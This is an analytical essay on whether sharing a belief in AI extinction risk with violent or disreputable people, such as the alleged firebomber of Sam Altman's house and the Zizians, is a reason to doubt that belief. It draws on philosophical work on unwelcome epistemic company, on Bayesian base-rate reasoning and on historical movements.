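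## When sharing a belief with bad people is a reason for doubt

A woman who accepts the extinction thesis may feel uneasy when she reads that the man accused of firebombing Sam Altman's house accepts it too. No critic has given her an argument, so she can't answer by pointing out a fallacy. She wants to know whether his agreement gives her a reason to reconsider.

A small philosophical literature discusses unwelcome company, meaning people who share your belief but whom you regard as immoral or unreliable. It began with Blanchard's *The Problem of Unwelcome Epistemic Company*. Blanchard noticed that people enjoy pointing out who else agrees with their opponents, but dismiss the same point when it is made about them. In 2016 an interviewer challenged Donald Trump for tweeting a line that some attribute to Mussolini, and Trump asked what difference it made who had said it. Noam Chomsky was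 equally unmoved by the charge that he agreed with the mainstream press about the Soviet Union. Blanchard thinks both men should have been more bothered.

### Four things that bad company might reveal

Some bad company is harmless. Osama bin Laden believed that the sky is blue, and nobody needs to check the sky because of it. Blanchard contrasts this case, Blue Sky, with one he calls Refugees. The believer, whom later papers name Cory, generally favours letting in more refugees. He hasn't read much about crime, but from following the news he has come to think that refugees commit more crimes than citizens do. Then he meets a white nationalist who thinks so too. The white nationalist's agreement might be evidence of any of four problems:

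- Falsity: Cory's belief is false.
- Malfunction: he reached it by a faulty process, whether or not it is true.
- Vice: the belief is connected with a moral fault of his, such as racism.
- Implication: he has missed something important about what is at stake in it.

Malfunction looks especially plausible here. White nationalists may generalise from lurid news stories about single crimes, and Cory may have done the same without sharing their politics. Vice is harder to judge, because racism could make people very likely to hold the belief even if most people who hold it aren't racists. Blanchard answers that anyone who tries to work out whether racists tend to hold the belief or its holders tend to be racists is already treating the bad company as a reason to check. Under Implication, the white nationalist may like the belief because it helps to justify closing the border, a use that hadn't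 occurred to Cory.

The moral problems can arise without the epistemic ones. In a case called Selectivity, a lecturer in 1930s Germany works with Fred, an antisemite who meticulously looks for faults in his Jewish colleagues' work and hardly looks at anyone else's. The lecturer notices that his own opinions match Fred's. These opinions may all be true and well supported, but he has reason to ask why he too has been looking for faults only in his Jewish colleagues' work.

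In Calculator it is the other way round. A diner works out a complicated tip, and her companion's calculator, which often makes the same slips as people do, shows the same figure. Only her sum is in doubt, not her character. Suppose that 90 of 100 diners get the tip right and 10 make the same common slip, and that the calculator independently makes that slip 40% of the time. It will match 54 of the diners who were right and 4 of those who slipped, so a match raises a diner's chance of being right from 90% to 93% (54 in 58). If the calculator slips 60% of the time, it matches 36 diners who were right and 6 who weren't, and the chance falls to 86%. Agreement from a calculator that is wrong 40% of the time is therefore still mildly reassuring. Blanchard accepts that agreement from a person who is right 51% of the time is likewise slight evidence for a belief, and that Falsity is a serious worry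 only about people who are wrong well over half the time.

What Cory learns about his own reasoning is higher-order evidence, which is about how well he formed a belief and not about the belief's subject matter. Joshi, in *Debunking Creedal Beliefs*, gives the example of a pilot at high altitude, where lack of oxygen can impair her judgment while her decisions still seem fine to her. Her altitude is a reason to rely less on her judgment, though it isn't evidence about the fuel or the weather. Philosophers disagree about how much such evidence should change. Worsnip, in *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, asks whether signs that a belief is irrational should lower a person's confidence in the belief itself, or only her opinion of her own reasoning. He thinks they should lower confidence in the belief. The alternative is hard to live by,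 because it would allow the pilot to say that her judgment is probably impaired and that she is as sure of her course as ever.

Blanchard rejects both ignoring unwelcome agreement, which would miss problems like Cory's, and always backing away from the shared belief, which is sure to lead to error wherever bad people happen to be right. He holds that unwelcome agreement always gives some reason to doubt, revise or recheck a belief, though the strength of that reason varies and other evidence can defeat it. "Always" is hard to reconcile with Blue Sky, where he says that the agreement poses no problem at all. Laypeople have more reason to worry than experts, who usually have independent evidence and know better why others believe what they do. But expertise offers less protection against Vice, since someone can know all the crime statistics without ever having examined her own attitude to refugees.

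### Levy's test

Levy (2020), in *When Is Company Unwelcome?*, agreed there was a problem but complained that Blanchard had given no test for it. To find one, he compared two people with equally controversial beliefs. Liu thinks that eggs keep longer in the fridge, against the passionate advice of his friends, and discovers that the leader of a white supremacist militia agrees with him. Jo thinks that Covid lockdowns will kill more people through economic damage than the virus would. She discovers that most people who share her view are vocal Trump supporters, whose politics she can't stand.

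Levy thinks that Jo has a reason to worry and Liu doesn't, even if experts support the two beliefs equally. The militia leader would presumably think the same about eggs if he weren't a racist. But people may oppose lockdowns because they care too little about the deaths of old people, or because they despise experts. Jo doesn't know all her own motives, so she can't be certain that she has no such motive.

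This suggests that sharing a belief with bad people is a reason for doubt whenever they would not hold it without their bad traits. Levy tried that rule and found a counterexample. Seanan reads in Newsweek that a certain drug cures Covid, and later learns that Trump promotes it and that his followers believe in it only because they are devoted to him. Their devotion gives her no reason to doubt the drug, because they would have embraced another one if he had named it, and she reached the belief without his help. Nnedi, by contrast, is new to the country and believes in the drug only because the president recommended it. When she learns that her fellow believers trust him only because of values she finds reprehensible, she should doubt him as a source, and therefore doubt the belief.

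Levy's final test has two parts, and failing either is enough. A believer has reason for doubt if there are grounds to suspect that:

1. the belief, as the bad company holds it, expresses some of the traits that make them unwelcome, or
2. the believer may have reached it by the same process as they did, and that process is unreliable.

The second part is uncontroversial. The first is less obvious, since Cory may have reached his belief by a different route from the white nationalists. Levy thinks sharing a belief with them should still worry him. Cory may have a bias he isn't aware of, or his evidence may be biased, because cable news reports refugees' crimes and seldom shows them living peacefully. Levy concludes that Cory should, at the very least, re-examine his belief.

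Vegetarians pass both parts of this test. Vegetarianism doesn't express what was abominable in Hitler, and responding to animal suffering is not the process that made him so unreliable. Even so, one advocate of vegetarianism wrote a book to show that Hitler wasn't a vegetarian.

### Why a bad judge rarely points away from the truth

Piovarchy (2023), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Ignore Unwelcome Epistemic Company*, thinks that such worries are nearly always misplaced. He starts with Falsity, and distinguishes unreliable people, whose answers have little or no connection with the truth, from anti-reliable people, who are wrong more often than chance, so that their believing something is evidence against it. Someone who calls fair coin tosses correctly half the time is unreliable, and her guesses are useless. But someone who called every toss wrongly would be as useful as someone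 who called every toss correctly, because one could always bet against him.

How often a person would be right by chance depends on the question. Someone who predicts the roll of a die and is wrong five times in six is doing no better than guessing. If he were wrong only four times in six, he would be right twice as often as chance, and his predictions would be useful to a gambler.

The paid alarmist in the earlier example warned about all 100 new technologies when only 10 were dangerous. He was wrong 90 times, but he wasn't anti-reliable, because he would have warned about anything. His warnings would be reassuring only if he warned about a larger share of the harmless technologies than of the dangerous ones. If he warned about 3 of the 10 dangerous ones and 63 of the 90 harmless ones, the chance of danger after a warning would fall from 10% to 3 in 66, or under 5%. But he couldn't build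 that record without some way of telling the two kinds apart. Piovarchy's central point is that to be consistently wrong, a person must respond to the evidence about as closely as someone who is consistently right, and then conclude the opposite. Hardly anyone can do that, and in ordinary circumstances nobody can even try to.

Most of us think we know plenty of anti-reliable people. Piovarchy thinks this is because we have seen people fail open questions. A clueless person asked to name the president will almost always be wrong, because there are so many wrong names, but will score about 50% on true-or-false questions unless those questions commonly mislead people.

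Given this distinction, Blanchard's own arithmetic example can support the opposite conclusion. He imagines someone who gets 95% of simple sums wrong and says that 35 and 15 make 50. Blanchard calls this perhaps some evidence, though hopelessly outweighed, that the answer is not 50. But suppose the person's mistakes are spread evenly over 95 other numbers, so that he gives each of them 1% of the time. Then he says "50" five times as often when 50 is right as when it is wrong, so his answer is evidence that 50 is right.

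Disagreeing with a bad judge also looks like a better policy than it is, because the opposite of a claim usually covers far more possibilities than the claim. If Peter predicts that a die will land on 3, "not 3" is a good bet whoever Peter is. Even if his predictions were always wrong, his guess would raise the chance of each other number only from one in six to one in five. A well-calibrated friend who gives another number a better than one-in-five chance would help more.

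Genuine cases of anti-reliability, where a person's opinion is evidence for the opposite one, usually depend on someone being reliable. Piovarchy imagines Charles, a university security guard who attends scientists' talks and believes the opposite of whatever he hears because he thinks the scientists are conspirators. A person who knew Charles but couldn't get into the talks would do well to reverse his opinions, since that would in effect be listening to the scientists. Similarly, a left-leaning Australian can infer from Trump's choice of a Supreme Court judge that she would dislike the judge. She can infer this because Trump is good at picking judges who share his values, not because he makes mistakes about them.

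The policy also gives different results depending on how the question is worded. Suppose a man is certain that AI will kill everyone. If he is asked whether the danger is close to nil, he says no, and a listener who reverses his answer moves towards LeCun. If he is asked whether the danger is about one in ten, he also says no, and reversing that answer moves her towards Hinton. To be anti-reliable on both questions, he would have to hold contradictory beliefs.

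MacIver, in *Valid arguments from my opponent believes something*, makes the best case on the other side. He thinks that when people hold an extremely false belief, as homeopaths and young-earth creationists do, the fact that they believe something else is often weak evidence against it. They look for supposed facts that support the first error, reject truths that conflict with it, and pick up new errors from the like-minded people they spend time with. This could make a creationist do worse than chance on the age of rocks. But the argument needs a known error to start from, and a critic can't use the extinction thesis, since its truth is what he is trying to settle. He could start from the Zizians' private theory about the halves of the brain, but MacIver advises giving more weight to the beliefs closest to the known error, and that theory has little to do with machine learning. MacIver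 also says that he wouldn't apply the rule too aggressively, and that it is easier to ignore such people's opinions than to treat them as evidence either way.

### Reversed stupidity

Piovarchy develops the slogan "Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence", the title of a 2007 essay by Yudkowsky. An entry of the same name on LessWrong, the rationalists' main website, explains that bad reasoning does not produce "antitrue" conclusions that one need only negate. A true theory has to make sense in its own terms, not just as a refutation of nonsense. Yudkowsky later applied the likelihood ratio to flying saucers. Many embarrassing people believe in them, he wrote, but "this cannot possibly be Bayesian evidence against the presence of aliens", unless aliens would suppress flying-saucer cults.

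Yudkowsky obviously has an interest in this rule, since he is the best-known person it protects from embarrassing followers. Piovarchy acknowledges taking some of his examples from Yudkowsky, who declined an offer of co-authorship. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, but readers can confirm its claims about coins and dice by hand.

The rule also applies to people who take stupid opposition as a compliment. A comment on *Seq Rerun Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence*, a page for discussing the essay, mocks bloggers who see idiotic attacks as proof that they are doing something right. It adds that a poorly punctuated death threat is no badge of honour. Similarly, a firebomb at Altman's gate does not show that he is right about AI.

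### Who else disagrees, and who is like you

Jo's case is still persuasive, and Piovarchy thinks this is because it involves disagreement. When she learns that the great majority of lockdown sceptics are vocal Trump supporters, she also learns that most other people, many of them sensible and well informed, disagree with her, which is a reason for doubt by itself. Nnedi's discovery involves the same implicit information, because to know that people trust the president on the drug only because of their bad values, she must know that people without those values don't trust him on it.

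Without this disagreement, sharing a belief with bad people gives us very little reason to doubt it. More than 81 million people voted for Joe Biden in 2020, and some of them were surely racists or murderers, but that doesn't show whether he was the better candidate. If each bad or foolish believer counted against a belief, we could get evidence about extraterrestrial life by counting the people at a convention of alien conspiracy theorists.

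Blanchard himself thinks disagreement is the more serious worry. He says a Christian should be more troubled by atheists and Muslims who reason as well as she does than by religious extremists who agree with her, because even a correct view will attract some bad reasoners. By the same reasoning, a doomer should be more troubled that LeCun disagrees with them than that the alleged firebomber agrees.

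That leaves Malfunction, where Piovarchy concedes that who else holds a belief can sometimes reveal that a faulty process produced it. Suppose a man believes that none of his friends like him. He knows that depressed people often believe this about themselves, and that depression is fairly common among people like him. He should trust the belief less until he has ruled depression out. Now suppose he sees a red apple. Some people wrongly believe an apple is red because they haven't noticed a red lamp shining on it. He shares their belief too, but it would be absurd to search the kitchen for lamps, because they rarely mislead people in ordinary kitchens.

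Piovarchy concludes that a believer should lower her confidence only if she learns that a faulty process is more common among people like her than she had assumed. If she learns that such a process exists, but not how common it is, she has only found another way anybody might be wrong. If it is common among people quite unlike her, that gives her no reason to doubt her own belief. And if she has already allowed for it, meeting another person affected by it gives her no new reason for doubt. Cory can be fairly sure that he isn't a white nationalist. If he is worried about implicit bias, he should find out how many people like him have it. White nationalists aren't evidence of that, because their bias is explicit.

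### What is left of the worry

Piovarchy has the better argument about Falsity. A critic could use agreement from the Zizians as evidence against the extinction thesis only if the Zizians had a record of doing worse than chance on yes-or-no questions about AI, and their crimes are not such a record. His argument about Malfunction is weaker, for a reason that matters to anyone in a movement.

He argues that bad company is by definition unlike us, because we reject its values or its way of thinking, and that we can therefore be somewhat confident that we don't share its errors. But people with different values can still form their beliefs in the same way. Two members of a forum may have picked up a belief from the same posts, in the same mood, even though one would never hurt anybody and the other is preparing an arson attack. The peaceful member's horror at the crime is no evidence of how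 either of them formed the belief. Levy's second condition covers this case well. People are also poor judges of how they formed their own beliefs, and Joshi cites research showing that even highly intelligent people tend to overlook their own biases.

Learning who else holds a belief can also change how much weight someone's word for it deserves. The blogger Scott Alexander showed how in a 2011 reply to Yudkowsky, *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information*. He imagines two respected archaeologists, both Mormons. One claims to have found evidence that Native Americans descend from the ancient Israelites, and the other that Zulus descend from Australian Aborigines. The claims sound equally odd, but Alexander would pay more attention to the second, since Mormons have a religious motive for the first. If he then learned of a large community of Mormons who read the Zulu claim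 into scripture, he would lose interest in that archaeologist's evidence too. As with the paid alarmist's warnings, his confidence in the claim would fall only to where it stood before he heard of the evidence. Piovarchy allows something similar in a footnote. If we know that a group is biased on a question, and a new witness turns out to resemble its members in more than sharing their belief, we should give her word less weight.

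Learning who else holds a belief can be a useful reminder even when it isn't evidence. Piovarchy distinguishes the two. Most depressed people already know that depression distorts beliefs about friends, and meeting another sufferer only brings this to mind. He is right that this isn't new evidence, but people don't keep everything they know in mind, and a reminder can help by prompting someone to check a belief she never examined. Blanchard's principle is easiest to defend as advice about when to recheck a belief. As a claim about evidence, it is almost impossible to refute, because whenever a critic finds a case where it doesn't matter who shares the belief, Blanchard can reply that there was a reason for doubt but it was very weak. Piovarchy suggests that some reasons are so weak that we do better to treat them as no reason at all.

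### Two believers

Suppose Nadia and Tom both believe the extinction thesis, and both read about the attack on Altman's house in April 2026. Nadia, an engineer, spent some months reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book and its critics' replies, noted where each premise seemed weak, and put the chance of extinction at 15%. Tom joined an online chat group during a lonely winter. Its members post countdowns to the end of the world, comfort those who have given up saving for a pension, and mock anyone who doubts. Tom puts the chance at 90%, though he has never read a full statement of the argument.

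There is no sign that the accused man or the Zizians are wrong about AI more often than right, so their belief in extinction risk is not evidence that it is false.

The first part of Levy's test is whether a belief expresses whatever makes the people who share it unwelcome company. Bankman-Fried is unwelcome because he was dishonest with other people's money, which has nothing to do with the extinction thesis. The alleged firebomber is unwelcome because of violence, but Levy's test is about traits that lead to beliefs, and if the charges are true, the belief seems to have led to the violence. Illness is a more plausible match. If he was psychotic, as his lawyer says, he was a poor judge of danger, and a disturbed and frightened mind might easily take up a belief in imminent extinction. This should concern Tom, who was frightened before he had heard any argument. Nadia has less cause to worry,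 although Levy would probably want her to check whether alarming stories about AI reach her more readily than dull ones, as stories about crimes by refugees do on cable news.

The second part of the test concerns a shared process, and the result depends heavily on how we describe what Nadia did. Levy says we should describe such processes coarsely, but gives no rule for how coarsely. If the accused man read the same book, he and Nadia share the process of reading Yudkowsky and Soares, but anyone who calls that process unreliable is already assuming that Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong. If we describe her process more narrowly, as weighing the book against its best critics, nothing suggests that he shares it or that it is unreliable. Nadia is therefore in roughly Seanan's position.

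Tom is closer to Nnedi, because he took the belief from a source he had never examined. Joshi offers a more exact way to judge how serious a problem that is. He argues that beliefs are likely to follow social rewards instead of evidence under three conditions: being wrong does the individual almost no harm, other people watch closely what he believes, and the evidence is too complex to check easily. Tom's belief meets the second and third. It also meets the first as long as all he does is post, since one person's opinion has almost no effect on AI policy. If he left college because of the belief, being wrong would harm him a lot. Joshi advises people in this position to lower their confidence. The conditions would apply equally to Tom if nobody had ever thrown a firebomb.

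Piovarchy would point to that last fact. Tom learns almost nothing from one stranger's arrest about how people in his own group formed their beliefs. But suppose he had assumed that 8 in 10 of them had worked through the argument, and a poll of the group shows that only 1 in 10 has. He has then learned that a faulty process is more common among people like him than he thought, and he should change his mind. If the others would have told him that AI will kill everyone whether or not they had good evidence, their agreement gave him no reason to believe it, however many of them there were. He should return to the estimate he would have made without them, say 5%, until he has read something on the subject.

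The moral problems affect Nadia as much as Tom. The accused man allegedly took the thesis as grounds for killing, while Nadia may have spent months on whether it is true without asking what it would permit. This is a case of Implication, and her reading hasn't prepared her for it. She and Tom both have reason to work out what they think the danger does not justify, though the answer affects the precaution claim and not the extinction thesis.

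On the factual question, Nadia can keep her belief largely unchanged, while Tom should drop most of his confidence and start reading. Neither result is evidence about what advanced AI would do. Tom may have been right by luck, in which case his new estimate is more reasonable than his old one but further from the truth. Nadia may be wrong even though the bad people who share her belief gave her no reason to doubt it, because one of the premises she accepted may be false, perhaps the one about whether people could stop such a system.

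The same tests can also count against someone who rejects the thesis. Worsnip describes a billionaire who sincerely believes, on arguments he finds convincing, that income tax is theft. The belief suits him so well that he should suspect that his wishes shaped it. Suppose a salesman at an AI company has read no more than Tom. All his colleagues laugh at the idea of extinction, and his shares would be worth little if governments took it seriously. He has at least as much reason as Tom to read the arguments.

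## Why a popular idea attracts badly behaved followers

Most defenders of the extinction thesis have a simpler answer to its critics than Piovarchy's. Any idea with enough followers will have some terrible ones, they say, so the terrible ones are no reason to reject it. The journalist Jesse Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, comes close to this when he objects to what he calls the Weirdo Argument. He grants that many people who worry about AI are odd, and that some Berkeley rationalists go to sex parties, but he doesn't think this is a reason to discount their claims. (He donates to effective altruism and says he may be biased.) Sex parties are not firebombs, though, so the reply needs a further step. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, supplies part of it by pointing out that almost everyone who worries about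 extinction from AI openly rejects violence. The whole argument would go like this:

1. Any large enough group of people includes some who do terrible things.
2. That is so whether the belief they share is true or false.
3. So terrible believers are about as likely to turn up if the belief is true as if it is false.
4. So their existence is hardly any evidence about the belief.

The first two premises are hard to deny, but the third doesn't follow from them. Even if true and false ideas both have some violent followers, false ones might have more.

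### An invented movement

Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 50,000 followers of political movements attacks somebody for the cause in a given year, and that a particular movement has 100,000 followers. The first figure is the base rate, meaning how common the conduct is in a comparable population. At that rate, the movement should have two attackers a year on average.

The number of attackers will vary from year to year. If many people each have a tiny chance of becoming an attacker, and don't influence one another, the probability of exactly k attackers in a year is e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!, where m is the yearly average and e is about 2.718. With an average of two, the chance of a year without any attackers is e^(−2), or about 13.5%, so the chance of at least one is about 86%.

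Suppose the critics are right that false ideas attract a worse crowd, and that a false idea of this size has an average of three attackers a year, compared with two for a true one. The chance that a false idea has at least one attacker in a year is then about 95%. Suppose also that a reader gives the idea a 20% chance of being true, then hears that a follower has attacked somebody. Out of 1,000 such ideas, 200 are true, and 173 of these have at least one attacker. The other 800 are false, and 760 of these have at least one. The reader should therefore lower her estimate from 20% to 173 in 933, or about 18.5%, a drop of only one and a half percentage points.

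The exact number of attackers matters a good deal more.

| Attackers in a year | Probability if the idea is true (two expected) | Probability if it is false (three expected) | A 20% credence becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.135 | 0.050 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.271 | 0.149 | 31% |
| 2 | 0.271 | 0.224 | 23% |
| 3 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 17% |
| 5 | 0.036 | 0.101 | 8% |

Exactly two attackers slightly favour the lower rate, and so slightly favour the idea being true. Someone who hears an anecdote about one attacker learns only that the number isn't zero, but counting them can reveal much more, especially over a longer period. Twenty attackers in ten years would raise the probability that the idea is true from 20% to about 62%, while thirty would lower it to under 3%.

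All of this assumes that false ideas have more violent followers. If followers of true and false ideas are violent at the same rate, the reader stays at 20% in every row, and even a count over a century wouldn't change that.

The top row is awkward for one kind of critic. *You can't trust violence*, a post on LessWrong, complains about people who tell doomers that anyone who really expected extinction would be bombing AI companies. Such a critic treats peaceful conduct as a sign that doomers are insincere. If he also treats a firebombing as a sign that they are wrong, he counts both peace and violence against them. This isn't strictly a contradiction, because sincerity and truth are different things. But if he assumes that false ideas breed violence, a peaceful year should make him take the thesis more seriously.

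The formula also assumes that attackers act independently. If the charges against the Zizians are true, they acted together, and the six deaths linked to them are closer to one event than to six. The assumption also fails if one attack inspires others.

### Counting the believers

The defenders' reply works best for popular ideas. If the invented movement had 1,000 followers instead of 100,000, with both rates unchanged, the chance of at least one attacker in a year would be about 2% for a true idea and 3% for a false one. A single attack would then lower the reader's probability that the idea is true from 20% to about 14%. The strength of the reply therefore depends on whether doomers are a large part of the public or a small circle.

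Politico surveyed 2,064 American adults in September 2026, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. That would mean about 45 million American adults believe this. If one in 50,000 of them became an attacker each year, there would be 900 attackers a year, so this invented rate is obviously far too high for people who merely tell a pollster they believe it.

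The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compiled 750 terrorist attacks and plots in the United States between January 1994 and July 2025, or about 24 a year across all causes (CSIS, 2025). If the 17% were as violent as other Americans, they would account for about four a year. Prosecutors allege fear of extinction by AI as a motive in only one attack of 2026, the firebomb at Altman's house, so there is no sign that the 17% are more violent than other Americans. This rough comparison is generous to the doomers, because it compares attacks for one cause with attacks and plots for all causes.

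Most of those 45 million have probably never done anything about it, and far fewer are committed. The AI publication Transformer reported in *The AI safety movement needs normies* that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred protesters marched on Anthropic's office in March 2026. The marchers are the wrong group to compare the accused man with, because his only known tie to any organisation was an open chat forum. Counting one attacker per 200 marchers would therefore make the movement look extraordinarily dangerous when it may not be. A critic who counts attackers as loosely connected as he was also has to count everyone else who is that loosely connected, and nobody knows how many there are.

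It is also not obvious which movement an attack belongs to. In *AI populism is a term that obscures more than it reveals*, Karpf disagrees with a writer who attributed the firebombing of Altman's house to broad popular anger at AI. Karpf thinks the suspect took Yudkowsky's book too seriously and belongs with the people who fear extinction. Four days before that attack, somebody fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis, while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep inside. The attacker left a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS". Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026) summarises a CSIS study that treats both incidents as terrorism by opponents of AI. But the people who had opposed the data centre in Gibson's district were worried about water, electricity and pollution, so only one of the two attacks that April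 was connected to the extinction thesis.

The number of believers is also changing. In 2023, 42% of American liberals were concerned about AI ending humanity, and YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* now puts the figure at 61%. Among conservatives it has barely moved, from 45% to 44%. If each believer is as likely to turn violent as before, more believers means more attacks. An increase in attacks therefore doesn't show that the idea has become more dangerous, let alone less likely to be true.

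### Who joins, who leaves and who makes the news

The number of people who believe in extinction risk can't fully explain the bad conduct, because it began before the idea was popular. The Zizians had already fallen out with the rationalists by 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. We need selection effects to explain them. These are patterns produced by who joins a group or who gets noticed, whether or not the group's belief is true.

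Unpopular ideas attract people who don't mind being unpopular. Some of them think unusually well for themselves, and others reject respectable opinion about nearly everything. Suppose a city of a million people has 10,000 contrarians, and one in ten of them will join any fringe group they hear of, compared with one in 10,000 of everyone else. The group will have 1,000 contrarians and 99 other members. If the idea later becomes respectable and a fifth of the city adopts it, the original contrarians will be about half a percent of its followers. None of this depends on whether the idea is true. *The Cult Deficit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the view that every truly innovative project has something cultish about it, and that a society without cults may also have stopped looking for new truths. That is too flattering to cults, but it is a good reason not to treat a group's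 odd early members as a sign that its idea is wrong.

Uneven news coverage adds a second distortion. Suppose two communities each account for 20 serious crimes. Reporters cover 18 of the crimes in the first community, where the criminals have a strange philosophy, but only two in the second, where they have ordinary motives. Opponents also select cases, as The Dossier did when it counted the second April incident against the doomers. The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026), which systematically tracked opposition to data centres, found that explicit and credible threats were only a fraction of the hostile material.

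A group's rate of violence can rise when members leave, even if nobody becomes more violent. If 10 of 1,000 members would consider violence and half of the others leave, the share who would consider it rises from 1% to about 2%. The people who remain also hear fewer objections.

The critics' best explanation of how a false belief could lead to bad conduct is probably that members who check it find the mistakes and leave, while those who never check stay, and careless people may be easier to talk into terrible things. This would work well for a belief that anyone can test, such as a prediction with a date, but the extinction thesis has not had such a test. People who have studied it for years still disagree, and many of those who stayed know the objections very well. People also leave for reasons unrelated to the evidence, such as a crime that makes the group embarrassing, and they would do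 so even if the idea were true.

### Brennan on the rationalist cults

The strongest case that more than chance is involved comes from inside the rationalist community, in Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, published in the magazine Asterisk in August 2025. By Brennan's count, the community has hosted perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, two of which came to think they were dealing with demons. Brennan interviewed ten people who had been in or near the groups, including Brennan's own former partners and the father of their child's best friend.

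The Zizians are the best known of these groups. Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, built a metaphysical system out of a roleplaying game. Its leader taught that everyone is selfish and self-deceived. Leverage Research set out to develop a complete theory of psychology. Its researchers began using "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes that pass from one person to another. Many later took the occult literally, and the organisation split into factions that fought each other with rituals.

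Brennan starts with the community's apparent promise, found in Yudkowsky's essays, that learning an art of thinking will make people brilliant and happy and put them among the few who shape humanity's future. No such art exists, but the promise appeals most to people with serious problems. Many members of the groups that went wrong were mentally ill, traumatised or out of work, and could hardly afford to leave. But vulnerability alone wasn't enough to make a group go wrong. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined a rationalist group house, and it helped him learn to program and recover.

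Brennan puts more weight on beliefs than academics who study cults usually do. Rationalists admire people who act on the implications of an idea, even when that means breaking rules. They also distrust ordinary experts, which leads some of them to look for one person who is "even more right". Brennan admits to speculating about the Zizians, since the group has no former members to ask, but is convinced that they fought their landlord and the police because of an obscure version of decision theory (the study of rational choice) in which one should always escalate when threatened. The Zizians had argued seriously for this theory long before anyone was hurt.

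Daily life mattered too. In the worst groups, people spent ten hours at a stretch analysing each other's motives, in one case to work out what eating the last chip meant. Members lived, worked and dated together, and rarely listened to outside critics. Groups with a job in the outside world were healthier. Even within Leverage, the team that started a cryptocurrency stayed fairly normal, while those that spent their days on psychological "debugging" did not. This comparison is more informative than a list of scandals because the teams drew on much the same sort of people.

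The last cause does involve AI. Someone who expects extinction within a few years may find it hard to care about being a nurse or a novelist. Most people lack the skills to work on AI safety, so some join whatever project claims to help, or spend months trying to fix the depression that keeps them from saving the world. The stakes can also make people feel very important. One interviewee said that when everything has cosmic meaning, a gunfight with the police may seem about as important as an argument over washing the dishes.

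Brennan had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether half a dozen bad groups is many or few for a community of this kind, particularly around San Francisco, where plenty of other people become obsessed with their own psychology. One interviewee suggested that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, just "more interestingly dysfunctional", and Brennan leaves that possibility open. Still, Brennan's account makes it hard to believe that the movement's size is the whole explanation. The Zizians' violence came out of particular ideas and a particular way of living, which other movements of the same size might lack.

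Brennan's causes count against the extinction thesis only if they would be weaker in a world where advanced AI really was deadly. In that world, a false promise of self-improvement would attract the same people, isolation would do the same damage, and fear of extinction would weigh on people just as heavily. So the causes can be real and the likelihood ratio for the thesis can still be close to 1.

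They do bear on the trust claim, because if many members of a community defer to someone who merely seems to have thought hard, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments. Brennan also advises believing an abstract chain of reasoning less the longer it is, above all when it concludes that hurting people is fine or that nothing else matters. That advice applies to the case for extinction risk, which has about five steps. However, Brennan notes that the rationalists' clearest successes were about events in the outside world, such as the Covid pandemic, and that their worst failures were about human psychology. What AI will do is a question about the outside world.

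### Four movements

History has examples of every combination of truth and violence.

| | Some followers were violent | Followers were peaceful, or nearly all were |
|---|---|---|
| True or just | Abolition of slavery (John Brown) | Ozone depletion |
| False | Aum Shinrikyo | The Millerites |

John Brown and his men killed five pro-slavery settlers in Kansas in 1856. Three years later he led about twenty followers in a raid on the federal armoury at Harpers Ferry, hoping to start a slave revolt. The first person they killed was a free Black railway worker. Virginia hanged Brown that December. Slaveholders cited him as proof of what abolitionism led to, though the raid did not make slavery any less wrong.

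In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases from spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed the warning for years, but the campaign against the gases is not known to have involved any bombings. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to limit the gases in 1987.

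Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious movement with perhaps 10,000 members in Japan. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted a war that would end the world. On 20 March 1995 his followers released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands. The Millerites followed William Miller, an American farmer and lay preacher, and expected Christ to return by 22 October 1844. Common estimates of their number range from 50,000 to 100,000, close to the size of the invented movement above. Their prediction was wrong, but they were almost entirely peaceful, and mobs sometimes attacked them.

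Four hand-picked cases show that each combination occurs, but not how often. To estimate the frequency, someone would have to list movements without first looking at how violent they were, then judge their beliefs without being influenced by who won. Abolition is also an imperfect comparison for the claim that AI could cause extinction, because it is a moral cause rather than a prediction.

The cases suggest that whether an idea is true matters less than other things in determining whether its followers turn violent. Asahara's followers killed because he told them to, and no leading doomer has given such an order. Miller's followers believed God would act whatever they did, so they had nothing to prevent. Brown had concluded that slavery would not end without bloodshed. Exame's account of the CSIS study gives a similar example from South Africa, where members of the African National Congress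 set up an armed wing in 1961, after the police had fired on protesters at Sharpeville and the government had banned the party. The researchers think that opponents of AI are more likely to turn violent if they come to believe that protests and elections can't stop it.

Doomers are closer to Brown than to Miller because they expect a catastrophe that people can still prevent, and they can name the companies responsible. The critics are right to see a danger in that. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, thinks that expecting an apocalypse makes people more willing to take extreme action. But she also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times, and hardly any of them have attacked anyone. The danger seems to come from a looming disaster combined with a human culprit and no peaceful way out.

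### What would show an excess

To show that doomers are unusually violent, a critic would have to decide in advance who counts as a doomer, for example anyone who has joined or donated to a campaign group, and then count the attacks they commit over a fixed number of years. He would need the same figures for comparable movements, perhaps those for animal rights or against nuclear power. The groups would also have to match in age and sex, because young men commit a large share of violence and the AI safety world is heavily male.

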